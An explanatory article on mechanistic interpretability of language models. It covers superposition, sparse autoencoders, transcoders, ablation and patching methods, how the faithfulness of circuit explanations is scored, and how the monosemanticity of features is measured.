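# Monosemantic features and the faithfulness of explanations of language models

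## Neurons, features and the tools that separate them

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain the outputs of neural networks in terms of their internal computations. Today it deals mostly with large language models, which predict text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. An explanation of such a model is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the output. A unit inside the model is monosemantic if it represents one concept, such as "Arabic script" or "plural subject". Since 2023 much of the field has worked on the assumption that explanations are more faithful when they are built from monosemantic parts of a model's internal activity. Researchers built two kinds of auxiliary network, the sparse autoencoder and the transcoder, to extract these parts because a language model's own units, its neurons, are often hard to interpret.

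### The transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer first turns each token of its input into a vector, a list of numbers with hundreds of entries in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from the current vector and adds the result to it. The residual stream is this running sum of the original vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described it as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and every layer takes its input from it and adds its output to it.

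Attention layers and MLP layers (short for multilayer perceptron) alternate. An attention layer moves information from one token's vector to another's. An MLP layer works on each token's vector separately. If h is the vector on arrival, one round of both gives

h′ = h + Attention(h)
h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

The MLP layer itself consists of two matrices with a simple function σ between them:

MLP(h′) = W₂ σ(W₁h′ + b₁) + b₂

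The function σ acts on each number separately. In the original transformer it was the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Each entry of σ(W₁h′ + b₁) is the activation of one neuron. The neuron's row in W₁ determines which inputs activate it, and its column in W₂ is the vector it adds to the residual stream, in proportion to its activation. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Many newer models use more elaborate MLP layers. Llama 3 has gated ones and DeepSeek-V3 has a mixture-of-experts design, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

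Because σ acts on each neuron separately, neurons are natural units to try to interpret. The residual stream has no such units, since rotating its whole space and rotating the weights around it to match would give a model that behaves identically. We therefore have no reason to expect any single coordinate of the stream to mean something.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Polysemantic neurons make a list of the active neurons in an MLP layer harder to read as a description of what the layer computed than it would be if each neuron stood for one concept.

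The best-known explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) set out in detail in *Toy Models of Superposition*. According to this hypothesis, a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in the space of activations, which corresponds to a combination of neurons. A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with d. Because nearly perpendicular directions overlap a little, the presence of one concept looks like the faint presence of others, an effect called interference.

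Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate this with colours. Suppose two dimensions have to hold three concepts, red, green and blue, and each gets a vector of length 1 at 120° to the other two:

- red = (1, 0)
- green = (−1/2, √3/2), about (−0.5, 0.87)
- blue = (−1/2, −√3/2), about (−0.5, −0.87)

The activation for a colour is the sum of these vectors, each multiplied by the amount of red, green or blue. The first coordinate varies with all three concepts and the second with green and blue, so neither belongs to a single concept. A later layer can recover the amount of a concept by taking the dot product of the activation with that concept's vector (multiplying entry by entry, then adding). Pure red has the activation (1, 0), and the dot products are 1 for red, −0.5 for green and −0.5 for blue. The two values of −0.5 are interference,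 and a ReLU turns them into zeros, which makes the reading exact.

Mixtures are harder to read. Red at strength 1 with green at strength 0.2 has the activation (0.9, 0.17). The dot products are 0.9 for red, −0.3 for green and −0.6 for blue, so the ReLU sets green to zero even though it was present. When all three colours are equally strong, their vectors cancel to (0, 0), which is also the activation for no colour at all. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that no method of reading the activation can tell these two cases apart. Likewise, a dark red (red at 1/3 and nothing else) and a salmon (red at 1, green and blue at 2/3) both give (1/3, 0).

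The ambiguity goes away if at most two of the colours can be present at once, because each activation then has only one possible recipe. The hypothesis therefore depends on sparsity, meaning that each concept is absent from most inputs. A program that searched for the recipe could in principle recover the faint green above, although a dot product followed by a ReLU does not.

Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce such arrangements. They trained small networks to store five concepts of unequal importance in two dimensions and reconstruct them. When the concepts were often present together, the network used one dimension for each of the two most important concepts and dropped the other three. When each concept was absent from 80% of inputs, the network stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. They called it "very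 unclear" how far such results carry over to real networks.

Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, and polysemantic neurons are weak evidence for it because they can arise in other ways. Shi and colleagues describe two concepts whose directions are perpendicular to each other and at 45° to the neuron axes. Both neurons respond to both concepts, even though the concepts' directions do not overlap. Bricken and colleagues describe a single on-off neuron in a model that must predict four equally likely, mutually exclusive outcomes. If the neuron fires for one outcome, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for two, the loss is ln 2, about 0.69, so training favours the polysemantic neuron even though the model has no superposition. Some recent studies also find individual MLP neurons more interpretable than the hypothesis would suggest.

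### Sparse autoencoders

If a model stores concepts as overlapping directions, researchers can try to recover those directions from a large sample of its activations. One method is sparse dictionary learning, which neuroscientists were already applying to natural images in the 1990s. It looks for a large set of vectors (the dictionary) such that each data point is close to a weighted sum of only a few of them. Two papers from the autumn of 2023 made it a research programme for language models. In September, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, applied it to the residual streams of two small models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. In October, Bricken and colleagues applied it to a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, using 8 billion activation vectors, and concentrated on a dictionary of 4,096 features. *Toy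 Models of Superposition* had already called some neurons monosemantic. Bricken and colleagues made monosemanticity the goal, put it in their title, and claimed that dictionary learning yields units "significantly more monosemantic than neurons". Both papers call these learned units features, though many authors also use the word for the concepts themselves. Dictionaries soon grew much larger. Shi and colleagues mention one of 34 million features for Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from the AI company Anthropic. Only about 12 million of those features were live; the rest were dead features, which almost never activate.

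Both papers used a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that takes an activation vector x from one place in the language model and is trained to reproduce it. The language model's weights do not change. An SAE works in three steps.

1. The encoder multiplies x by a matrix E and adds a bias b. E has one row for each feature, and there are usually several times as many features as x has entries.
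2. A ReLU replaces the negative results with zero. This gives the feature activations, z = ReLU(Ex + b). In a well-trained SAE nearly all of them are zero for any one input.
3. The decoder computes the reconstruction x̂ = Dz + c. Each column of D is the direction of one feature, so x̂ is a sum of a few directions, weighted by their features' activations, plus a constant c.

Training adjusts E, D, b and c to minimise a loss with two terms:

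L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between x and x̂. The second is the sparsity penalty, scaled by λ. Counting the active features would penalize them more directly, but a small change in the weights almost never alters the count, so gradient descent could not reduce it. Designers usually also fix the length of each column of D at 1. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty by shrinking z and lengthening the columns of D, without making z any sparser.

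The colour example shows what the loss does. Suppose an SAE has learned the three colour vectors and uses them as both the rows of E and the columns of D, as Cunningham and colleagues did with the directions in their SAEs. Let the biases be zero, λ = 0.1, and the activation be red with faint green, x = (0.9, 0.17).

- The encoder gives Ex = (0.9, −0.3, −0.6).
- The ReLU gives z = (0.9, 0, 0).
- The decoder gives x̂ = 0.9 × (1, 0) = (0.9, 0).
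- The reconstruction error is 0.17², about 0.03, and the penalty is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so the loss is 0.12.

The SAE represents the activation as red and leaves the green in the error. It could reduce the loss slightly more by understating the red. A bias of −0.05 on the red feature lowers its activation to 0.85, which raises the error to 0.0325, lowers the penalty to 0.085, and gives a loss of 0.1175. Barez and colleagues call this the shrinkage effect, and several later designs avoid it. A Top-k SAE drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest feature activations. A gated SAE computes separately whether a feature is active and how strongly, and penalises only the first computation. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each feature and leaves values above it unchanged.

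A slower algorithm that solved for the best recipe separately for each activation would have found the green. Bricken and colleagues chose the weaker method because it scales to billions of activations and because they worried that a stronger one might recover information that the language model itself cannot use. An encoder made of one matrix and a ReLU can do roughly what an MLP layer can. The argument is plausible, but Shi and colleagues note that a later paper repeated it without testing it.

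### Transcoders

An SAE models what an activation contains, but not how the next layer transforms it. To connect a feature before an MLP layer with a feature after it, a researcher has to go through all the neurons in between, and the strength of the connection changes with the input. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, give the example of a feature for Polish surnames. A test on one sentence may show that this feature helps activate a later feature, but not whether English surnames would have the same effect or whether Polish surnames always do.

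A transcoder has the same parts as an SAE but a different target. It reads the input of an MLP layer and learns to predict the layer's output:

T(x) = D ReLU(Ex + b) + c
L = ‖MLP(x) − T(x)‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

where z = ReLU(Ex + b), as before. If the input is (0.9, 0.17) and the MLP layer turns it into (0, 2), an SAE on the input should return (0.9, 0.17) and a transcoder should return (0, 2). The transcoder is in effect a wider MLP layer, with few units active at a time, that can stand in for the original one.

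This makes connections between layers simpler to compute. The direct contribution of a feature in one transcoder to a feature in a later one, at the same token, is a product:

(activation of the earlier feature) × (its column of D · the later feature's row of E)

Only the first factor depends on the input. The second is fixed once training ends, so researchers can read it from the weights without running any text through the model. Dunefsky and colleagues used the same idea to compute which tokens most strongly drive a given feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small. For one feature the top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests surnames, mainly Polish ones. Shi and colleagues caution that the fixed factor describes the transcoder, and describes the language model only as far as the transcoder matches the layer it replaces. They also note that the calculation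 takes the attention patterns as given and does not explain them. Cross-layer transcoders, a later extension, also predict the outputs of subsequent MLP layers.

### Ablation, patching and steering

A neuron or feature can accompany a behaviour without contributing to it. Researchers test whether it contributes by changing its activation while the model runs and comparing the outputs.

Ablation sets a unit to zero or to its average value. When Bricken and colleagues removed a feature that was active mainly on Arabic script, the model became worse at predicting Arabic-script tokens.

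Activation patching replaces a model's activations on one input with activations saved from a run on another. Cunningham and colleagues ran a model on sentences such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to" and copied in feature activations, a few at a time, from a run with Vanessa in place of Bob. They needed to copy fewer SAE features than principal components (the directions along which activations vary most) to bring the model's predictions equally close to those for the Vanessa sentence.

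Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activations, or holds a feature at a chosen value, to change the output in a particular way. Bricken and colleagues prompted their one-layer model with the numbers 1 to 10, held the Arabic-script feature at the highest value they had observed, and sampled continuations to check that the feature affected the output as they expected from its label.

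## What makes an explanation faithful

Ablation, patching and steering can show whether a unit contributes to an output. Showing whether a whole explanation reflects the computation behind that output is harder, and researchers have used "faithful" to mean several things.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separated faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. Earlier papers often confused the two. The paper's example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, since the judge has no reason to doubt it.

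They argue that human ratings measure only plausibility, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would not need the explanation. They also argue that an explanation can help users make better decisions without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would do better by trusting the explanations that look more sensible, even though the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. A follow-up, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), treats plausibility as a goal of whoever gives the explanation and calls pursuing it an ethical issue.

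The distinction between plausible and faithful explanations matters for monosemantic features because a short, clear label makes an explanation more plausible whether or not it is faithful. The distinction matters equally for the reasoning a model writes before its answer.

Jacovi and Goldberg also argued that faithfulness should be a matter of degree. An explanation simpler than the model leaves something out, so it will be wrong for some inputs. Rejecting a method because of one counterexample would therefore mean rejecting every method.

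### Behavioural, causal and mechanistic faithfulness

Nobody can observe a model's reasoning process directly, so researchers rely on proxies. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls faithfulness an open validation problem, since these proxies rest on different assumptions and their verdicts can vary between tasks and models. Much of the disagreement becomes clearer once we separate three senses of the word:

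- **Behavioural faithfulness:** the explanation, run alone, reproduces the model's output.
- **Causal faithfulness:** the explanation correctly predicts what happens when someone changes the model's internals.
- **Mechanistic faithfulness:** the explanation's steps are the steps the model takes.

Each sense of faithfulness is stronger than the one before. A causally faithful explanation is also behaviourally faithful, because behavioural faithfulness covers the case where nobody changes the model's internals. A mechanistically faithful explanation is also causally faithful, because it has the same steps as the model and so gives the right result for any change to those steps. The reverse does not hold, since a table of a model's inputs and outputs is behaviourally faithful but makes no predictions about the model's internals.

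Two sorting algorithms show the difference between causal and mechanistic faithfulness. Suppose a program sorts three numbers by selection sort: it finds the smallest number, swaps it into first place, and then does the same with the rest. Someone explains the program as insertion sort, which works from left to right and inserts each number where it belongs among the earlier ones. Both algorithms sort every list correctly, so the explanation is behaviourally faithful. They sort the list (2, 3, 1) as follows:

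| | Selection sort (the program) | Insertion sort (the explanation) |
|---|---|---|
| After the first pass | (1, 3, 2) | (2, 3, 1) |
| Output | (1, 2, 3) | (1, 2, 3) |
| Output if the 3 becomes 9 after the first pass | (1, 2, 9) | (1, 2, 9) |
| Output if the 3 becomes 0 after the first pass | (1, 0, 2) | (2, 0, 1) |

Causal faithfulness is relative to the changes that someone has tried. A tester who only raised the largest number would find every prediction correct, even though the proposed algorithm was wrong. Changing the 3 to 0 would reveal the mistake.

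Jacovi and Goldberg found that many existing tests assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. The sorting example shows that different reasoning can produce the same outputs, so half of this assumption is false. The other half is still useful, because an explanation that gives different outputs from the model is unfaithful. Behavioural tests can therefore show that an explanation is unfaithful, but not that it is faithful.

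### Scoring a circuit

A circuit is a small set of a model's units and connections that researchers propose as the cause of a behaviour. To test one, they ablate everything outside it and measure how much of the behaviour is left. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, did this for subject-verb agreement, where a model has to continue "The parents" with "are" and not "is". Let m be the task score, such as the log-probability of the correct verb form minus that of the wrong one. Let M be the whole model, C the circuit, M∖C the model without the circuit, and ∅ the model with everything ablated. Then

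faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))
completeness = (m(M∖C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Subtracting m(∅) removes the score the model gets without information about the particular input. Suppose the whole model scores 4, the fully ablated model 0.5, and the circuit alone 3.3. Then faithfulness is (3.3 − 0.5) / (4 − 0.5) = 2.8 / 3.5 = 0.8. If the model scores 0.85 without the circuit, completeness is (0.85 − 0.5) / 3.5 = 0.1.

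*RelP* (2025) states that the ideal circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Completeness is the share of the behaviour that the model can still produce without the circuit. The name is misleading, because a lower score means a more complete circuit, but *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) still uses the same two scores. Faithfulness can also exceed 1, since some units make the correct answer less likely and a circuit that omits them may outperform the whole model.

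A high faithfulness score is evidence of behavioural faithfulness. It shows that the chosen units are enough to produce the behaviour under a particular kind of ablation. The score does not depend on how a researcher labels the units, so it does not test an account of what each unit does.

### Redundant sub-circuits

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) uses an imagined model to explain why a circuit also needs the completeness test. The model has two identical, separate sub-circuits, C₁ and C₂, whose results feed into an OR operation, so either is enough for the behaviour. Suppose the model scores 4 if at least one sub-circuit works and 0.5 otherwise.

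| Proposed circuit | m(C) | Faithfulness | m(M∖C) | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C₁ alone | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| C₁ and C₂ | 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

C₁ alone gets a perfect faithfulness score, even though it is only half the mechanism. Its completeness score is the worst possible, because C₂ takes over when C₁ is removed.

Their own test of completeness was stricter. For every subset K of the circuit, the circuit without K and the model without K should score about the same. If K is all of C₁, the empty circuit scores 0.5, while the model without C₁ still scores 4. The completeness formula above covers only the case where K is the whole proposed circuit.

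Researchers found redundancy in GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each (the parallel units that make up an attention layer). They studied indirect object identification, such as continuing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They scored the model by the logit difference between the two names, where a logit is the number the model assigns to a token before converting these numbers into probabilities. Three "name mover" heads copied the right name to the output. When the researchers ablated all three at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. They selected eight of these as "backup name movers" and suggested that the model had learned this redundancy from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network.

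Their final circuit had 26 heads and recovered 87% of the model's performance, coming within 0.46 of the whole model's logit difference of 3.56. A smaller circuit without the backup heads came within 0.1, so it looked better on faithfulness alone. Removing random sets of heads, or one class of heads at a time, showed that the smaller circuit was incomplete but revealed no large gap between the full circuit and the model. A search for the set of heads K whose removal produced the largest gap then found gaps of up to 3.09 for the full circuit, almost as large as the model's original logit difference. The 26 heads therefore account for most of the model's performance in normal operation, but not for everything the model can fall back on when heads are removed.

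Standard search methods are prone to this kind of omission. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of looking for important connections. Both patch activations between a run on a normal input and a run on a corrupted one, a similar text with a different answer. Noising copies activations from the corrupted run into the normal run, and denoising copies them the other way.

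- If the third unit needs both inputs (AND), corrupting either one breaks the behaviour, but restoring only one does not bring it back. Noising finds both connections, and denoising can miss them.
- If either input is enough (OR), corrupting one changes nothing, but restoring one brings the behaviour back. Denoising finds both connections, and noising can miss them.
- If the contributions add up, both methods find both connections.

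Most circuit searches use noising, so they tend to miss redundant parts. Chen and colleagues run both noising and denoising and compare the results, which also shows which connections act as AND gates and which act as OR gates.

### The choice of ablation

All these scores depend on what "removing" a unit means. The simplest option, zero ablation, sets the unit's activation to zero, but Wang and colleagues point out that zero is an arbitrary value and that later units may rely on the unit's average activation as a constant. Mean ablation keeps the average and removes what varies, but researchers must choose which texts to average over. Wang and colleagues used sentences with the same grammar as the task's but with three different names, because the task's own sentences all repeat a name and their average would have preserved that information.

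An invented example shows how much can depend on this. Unit a is in the circuit and favours the right name with strength 4. Unit b is outside it and has the value 1, and the task score is a × b. Averaged over many sentences with varied names, a is 0. The faithfulness of a circuit that contains only a is then:

| What b represents | Zero ablation | Mean over task sentences | Mean over three-name sentences |
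|---|---|---|---|
| A constant, equal to 1 on all text | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A signal that a name is repeated | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Only the last column is sensible in both rows, because a circuit's score should drop when it omits the signal that a name is repeated, but not when it omits a constant.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, replace everything outside the circuit with activations from a corrupted input, such as "The key on the cabinet" in place of "The keys on the cabinet". This also changes the bottom of the scale, because a fully corrupted model confidently prefers the wrong verb instead of being undecided between "is" and "are". It might score −4 where the original scores 4. A circuit that scored 3.3 would then have a faithfulness of (3.3 + 4) / (4 + 4), about 0.91, compared with 0.8 in the earlier example. Faithfulness scores are comparable between papers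 only if the papers use the same ablation.

The choice also affects which circuit a search finds. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) searched GPT-2 small for circuits that perform indirect object identification, using thousands of combinations of published settings. The combination of ablation method and corrupted text accounted for 79% of the variation in the logarithm of circuit size.

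### Causal abstraction

A circuit identifies the parts of a network that perform a computation, but it doesn't describe the computation. Causal abstraction, a framework that Atticus Geiger and others developed for neural networks, tests whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure. The researcher writes an algorithm with intermediate variables, proposes which activations hold each variable, and checks whether the algorithm and the network respond the same way to the same changes.

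A researcher might hypothesize that a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z, first computes s = x + y and then adds z. To test this, the researcher runs the network on (1, 2, 3), where s should be 3, and on (4, 5, 9), where s should be 9. The researcher then performs an interchange intervention by rerunning the network on (1, 2, 3) with the activations thought to hold s copied in from the second run. According to the hypothesized algorithm, the output should now be 9 + 3 = 12. If those activations held y + z instead, the output would be 1 + 14 = 15. The interchange-intervention accuracy is the proportion of such tests in which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

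This tests causal faithfulness more thoroughly than ablation does, because it checks what a set of activations represents as well as whether it matters. Even an accuracy of 1 does not establish the mechanism. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) notes that incompatible algorithms can both score highly on the same network, and that a flexible enough mapping between variables and activations can give a high score to an algorithm the network does not implement. It cites work by Sutter and colleagues in which causal abstraction methods produced explanations of random networks. Méloux and colleagues say that the accuracy score omits part of the original theory, which requires an explanation to account for all of the network's states and to justify leaving out any component.

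### Explanatory faithfulness

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) starts from the idea that a trained network contains an explanation of its own behaviour, the "ur-explanation", which consists of its internal computations over the representations it has learned. The paper calls an explanation of the network explanatorily faithful to the extent that it matches the ur-explanation. Specifically, the explanation should predict activations sᵢ at each layer i that closely match the model's actual activations xᵢ on the inputs in question.

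This definition comes close to mechanistic faithfulness and makes it measurable. The insertion-sort explanation fails because it predicts (2, 3, 1) after the first pass, while the program has (1, 3, 2). The definition does not specify how close a match has to be, and a layer-by-layer comparison does not test what happens within a layer. A transcoder could match an MLP layer's output but compute it differently, as researchers have shown in toy models.

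A full record of the model's calculations on an input also trivially satisfies the definition, because it matches every activation exactly, but it doesn't help anyone understand the model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept this and say that a good explanation must also be compact and use the concepts that the network has learned. An explanation has to give up some faithfulness to become readable, which is another reason to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree.

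One argument for the existence of a single ur-explanation is a version of the "no miracles" argument from the philosophy of science, which holds that scientific theories' accurate new predictions would be a miracle if the theories were not at least roughly true. Similarly, a network's success on new data would be a miracle if its internal representations did not correspond to real structure in the data. The same reasoning is then applied to the researcher's explanation. If it predicts the activations at every layer, and those activations pass causal tests as representations, it would be a remarkable coincidence for it to be far from the model's own. The first step gives good reason to think there is an explanation to find, but the second works only if a wrong explanation would be unlikely to pass the tests.

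### When several explanations pass the same test

Méloux and colleagues examined how hard it is, using networks small enough for them to enumerate circuits and candidate explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler operations, such as "(A or B) and not (A and B)" or "(A and not B) or (B and not A)". They found that

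- 85 different circuits, each run alone, reproduced the network's output perfectly;
- each of these circuits had on average about 536 consistent readings, meaning ways of assigning logic gates to its neurons;
- two candidate algorithms had 159 mappings onto the network between them with perfect interchange-intervention accuracy, and each algorithm had at least one.

As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. The number fell when a network had to compute several gates at once, though only up to four. Large language models perform many more tasks, so these counts may not apply to them.

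Conflicting explanations also occur outside such exhaustive searches. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) mention two research groups that gave apparently valid but inconsistent explanations of the same model on an algorithmic task. Mahale obtained 7,561 usable circuits from GPT-2 small and used a fixed program to turn each into a short statement of where in the model the behaviour arises and how many components it involves. Two randomly chosen circuits gave different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement placed the behaviour in early layers, and the next most common placed it in late layers. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections. This is partly because the circuits differed in size, with some having 10 connections and others 10,000. Among circuits of equal size, the statements still named different layers in 27% of pairs, compared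 with 38% for random circuits. The circuits therefore reflect something real about the model, but not enough to settle where the behaviour arises.

Some of this variety is harmless. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that explanations depend on a chosen level of detail, so one circuit must have more than one explanation. A coarse and a fine description of the same steps can both be right. But a difference in level of detail does not account for circuits that place the behaviour in different layers, or algorithms that go through different intermediate results.

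Richer tests can rule out some of the rival explanations, as changing the 3 to 0 ruled out insertion sort. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends them for cases like the OR example, in which each of several pathways is sufficient on its own. The obstacle is the number of possible tests, since a circuit of 26 heads has 2²⁶ (about 67 million) subsets that one could remove, and nobody knows in advance which will be informative.

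Another reply is to choose between rival explanations as scientists do. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi list qualities that make an explanation more likely to be true, including simplicity, success on data that was unavailable when it was devised, and being hard to adjust to fit contrary evidence. Preferring simpler explanations rules out those with needless parts, but Méloux and colleagues found that it still left more than one explanation of their networks. It can also favor a wrong explanation. When two redundant pathways feed an OR gate, an explanation with one pathway is simpler than the correct explanation with both, and this preference gives no reason to choose one pathway over the other.

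Realists reply that the network carries out one particular computation, regardless of what the tests can detect. They may well be right, but identifying that computation still requires evidence that distinguishes it from the alternatives.

Pragmatists do not need a unique explanation. They accept any explanation that helps people predict and control the model, even if another does so equally well. But explanations that fit every test so far can give different predictions for new inputs, which is where people most need to predict the model. It therefore helps to test an explanation's predictions on new inputs. Wang and colleagues reasoned that if GPT-2 small finds the indirect object by discarding the repeated name, repeating both names should cause more errors. When they added a sentence that mentioned Mary a second time, the share of cases in which the model rated the wrong name more likely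 rose from 0.7% to 23%. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, the share was 0.4%. Any circuit that detects repeated names would lead to the same prediction, so the result supports their account of the algorithm more than their choice of heads.

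## What monosemanticity is and how it is measured

Faithfulness is a property of a whole explanation, whereas monosemanticity, or responding to only one concept, is a property of a single unit.

In synthetic data, where researchers choose the concepts themselves, they can measure polysemanticity exactly. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, give each concept a direction v and compare it with the unit's direction u:

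polysemanticity of u = 1 − (the largest value of cos²(u, v) for any concept v)

A unit that points along one concept scores 0. If it points halfway between two perpendicular concepts, its cosine with each is 1/√2 and it scores 1 − ½ = 0.5. Nobody has a list of the true concepts in a language model, so measures for real units use substitutes for that list.

### Sparsity, disentanglement and interpretability

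Monosemanticity is easy to confuse with three other properties. These invented examples each have one of the four properties and lack the others:

| Property | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Monosemanticity | Each unit responds to one concept | Each unit responds to one point of Georgian grammar. Most sentences activate dozens of units, the units' directions overlap, and the researcher knows no Georgian. |
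| Sparsity | Few units are active at once | Each word activates one of 1,000 units, chosen at random. |
| Disentanglement | One can change each factor without changing the others | A model stores hundreds of factors in perpendicular directions, but none lines up with a unit, so every unit responds to all of them. |
| Interpretability | A person can describe the unit | Three units respond to "French or legal text", "legal or medical text" and "medical or French text". |

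The difference between sparsity and monosemanticity matters most in practice, because an SAE's loss has a sparsity penalty but no term for monosemanticity. Suppose two concepts have perpendicular directions of length 1 and always occur together. Two monosemantic features, each with an activation of 1, have a total penalty of 2λ. A single feature that points halfway between them needs an activation of √2 to give the same reconstruction, so its penalty is only about 1.41λ, and training favours it. Mencattini and colleagues prove a similar result for simplified SAEs with a fixed limit on the number of active features, where mixing two concepts lowers the loss if they occur together often enough.

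Zhang and Wang (2026) point out in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* that monosemanticity is a property of individual features, so a dictionary of monosemantic features could still be poor because it contains duplicates or leaves concepts out.

### What counts as one concept

A neuron for "car" and a feature for "red 1960s car" both look monosemantic. But the neuron responds to many concepts if our list has a separate entry for every kind of car, and the feature combines three if the list has "red", "1960s" and "car". The usual definitions don't cover the neuron in the first case, because it responds to several concepts but not to unrelated ones. Zhang and Wang conclude that we can check monosemanticity only against a set of concepts fixed at a stated level of detail.

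*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) describes concepts like these as a hierarchy of parent and child features, which ordinary SAEs often handle badly. One problem is feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary has several features for kinds of car instead of one for "car". Another is feature absorption, in which a narrower feature for red 1960s cars activates on those cars and the "car" feature does not. Absorption means one fewer feature is active, but the "car" feature then represents "cars other than red ones from the 1960s", which few people would count as a concept.

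The verdict also depends on whether weak activations count. Suppose the two units respond to a collection of images like this:

- The neuron has an activation of 8 on 100 cars, of which 10 are red 1960s cars, and an activation of 1 on 100 cat faces.
- The feature has an activation of 10 on the 10 red 1960s cars, 3 on 30 other cars, and 1 on 60 tomatoes.

The share of each unit's activations that fall on the concept is then:

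| Unit | Concept | All activations count equally | Weighted by strength | Only activations above 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron | Car | 50% | 89% | 100% |
| Neuron | Red 1960s car | 5% | 9% | 10% |
| Feature | Car | 40% | 76% | 100% |
| Feature | Red 1960s car | 10% | 40% | 100% |

The feature for "red 1960s car" can look perfectly monosemantic or almost entirely polysemantic, depending on how much weak activations count. Neither extreme is clearly right, because weak activations may be mostly interference, but later layers receive them too, and there can be many more of them than strong ones.

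### Predicting activations from a label

The most widely used measures are auto-interpretability scores, which test whether a language model can predict a unit's activations from a written label. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) introduced simulation scoring in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. It has three steps:

1. An explainer model sees passages of text with the unit's activation on each token, and writes a label.
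2. A simulator model sees the label and some other text, and predicts the activation on each token.
3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

Suppose the actual activations on five tokens are 0, 0, 8, 0 and 2, and the simulator predicts 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0. The correlation is 0.97, although the label missed the weak activation. Outliers can hide even more, because simulators usually predict on a scale of about ten levels that runs up to the unit's highest activation. Zhang and Wang note that one extreme value therefore puts very different activations into the same level. If the highest activation is 100, everything from 1 to 9 falls into the lowest level.

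In detection scoring, a judge model predicts only whether the unit was active, so a weak activation counts as much as a strong one. On the five tokens above, the same label would score four out of five. But detection scoring can fail for rare features. Zhang and Wang imagine a feature that responds to mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up about one token in 10,000. A random sample of 1,000 tokens has a 90% chance of containing neither. If it contains neither, the label "Socrates" gets a perfect score, as does any other label that leads the judge to predict "inactive" every time. Using equal numbers of active and inactive examples helps. If the two triggers are equally common, a judge given the label "Socrates" classifies all the inactive examples and half of the active ones correctly, so the label scores 75%.

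A better label, "Socrates or Los Angeles", would score 100%, even though the feature is plainly polysemantic. Auto-interpretability scores measure how well someone can describe a unit, which is closer to interpretability than to monosemanticity.

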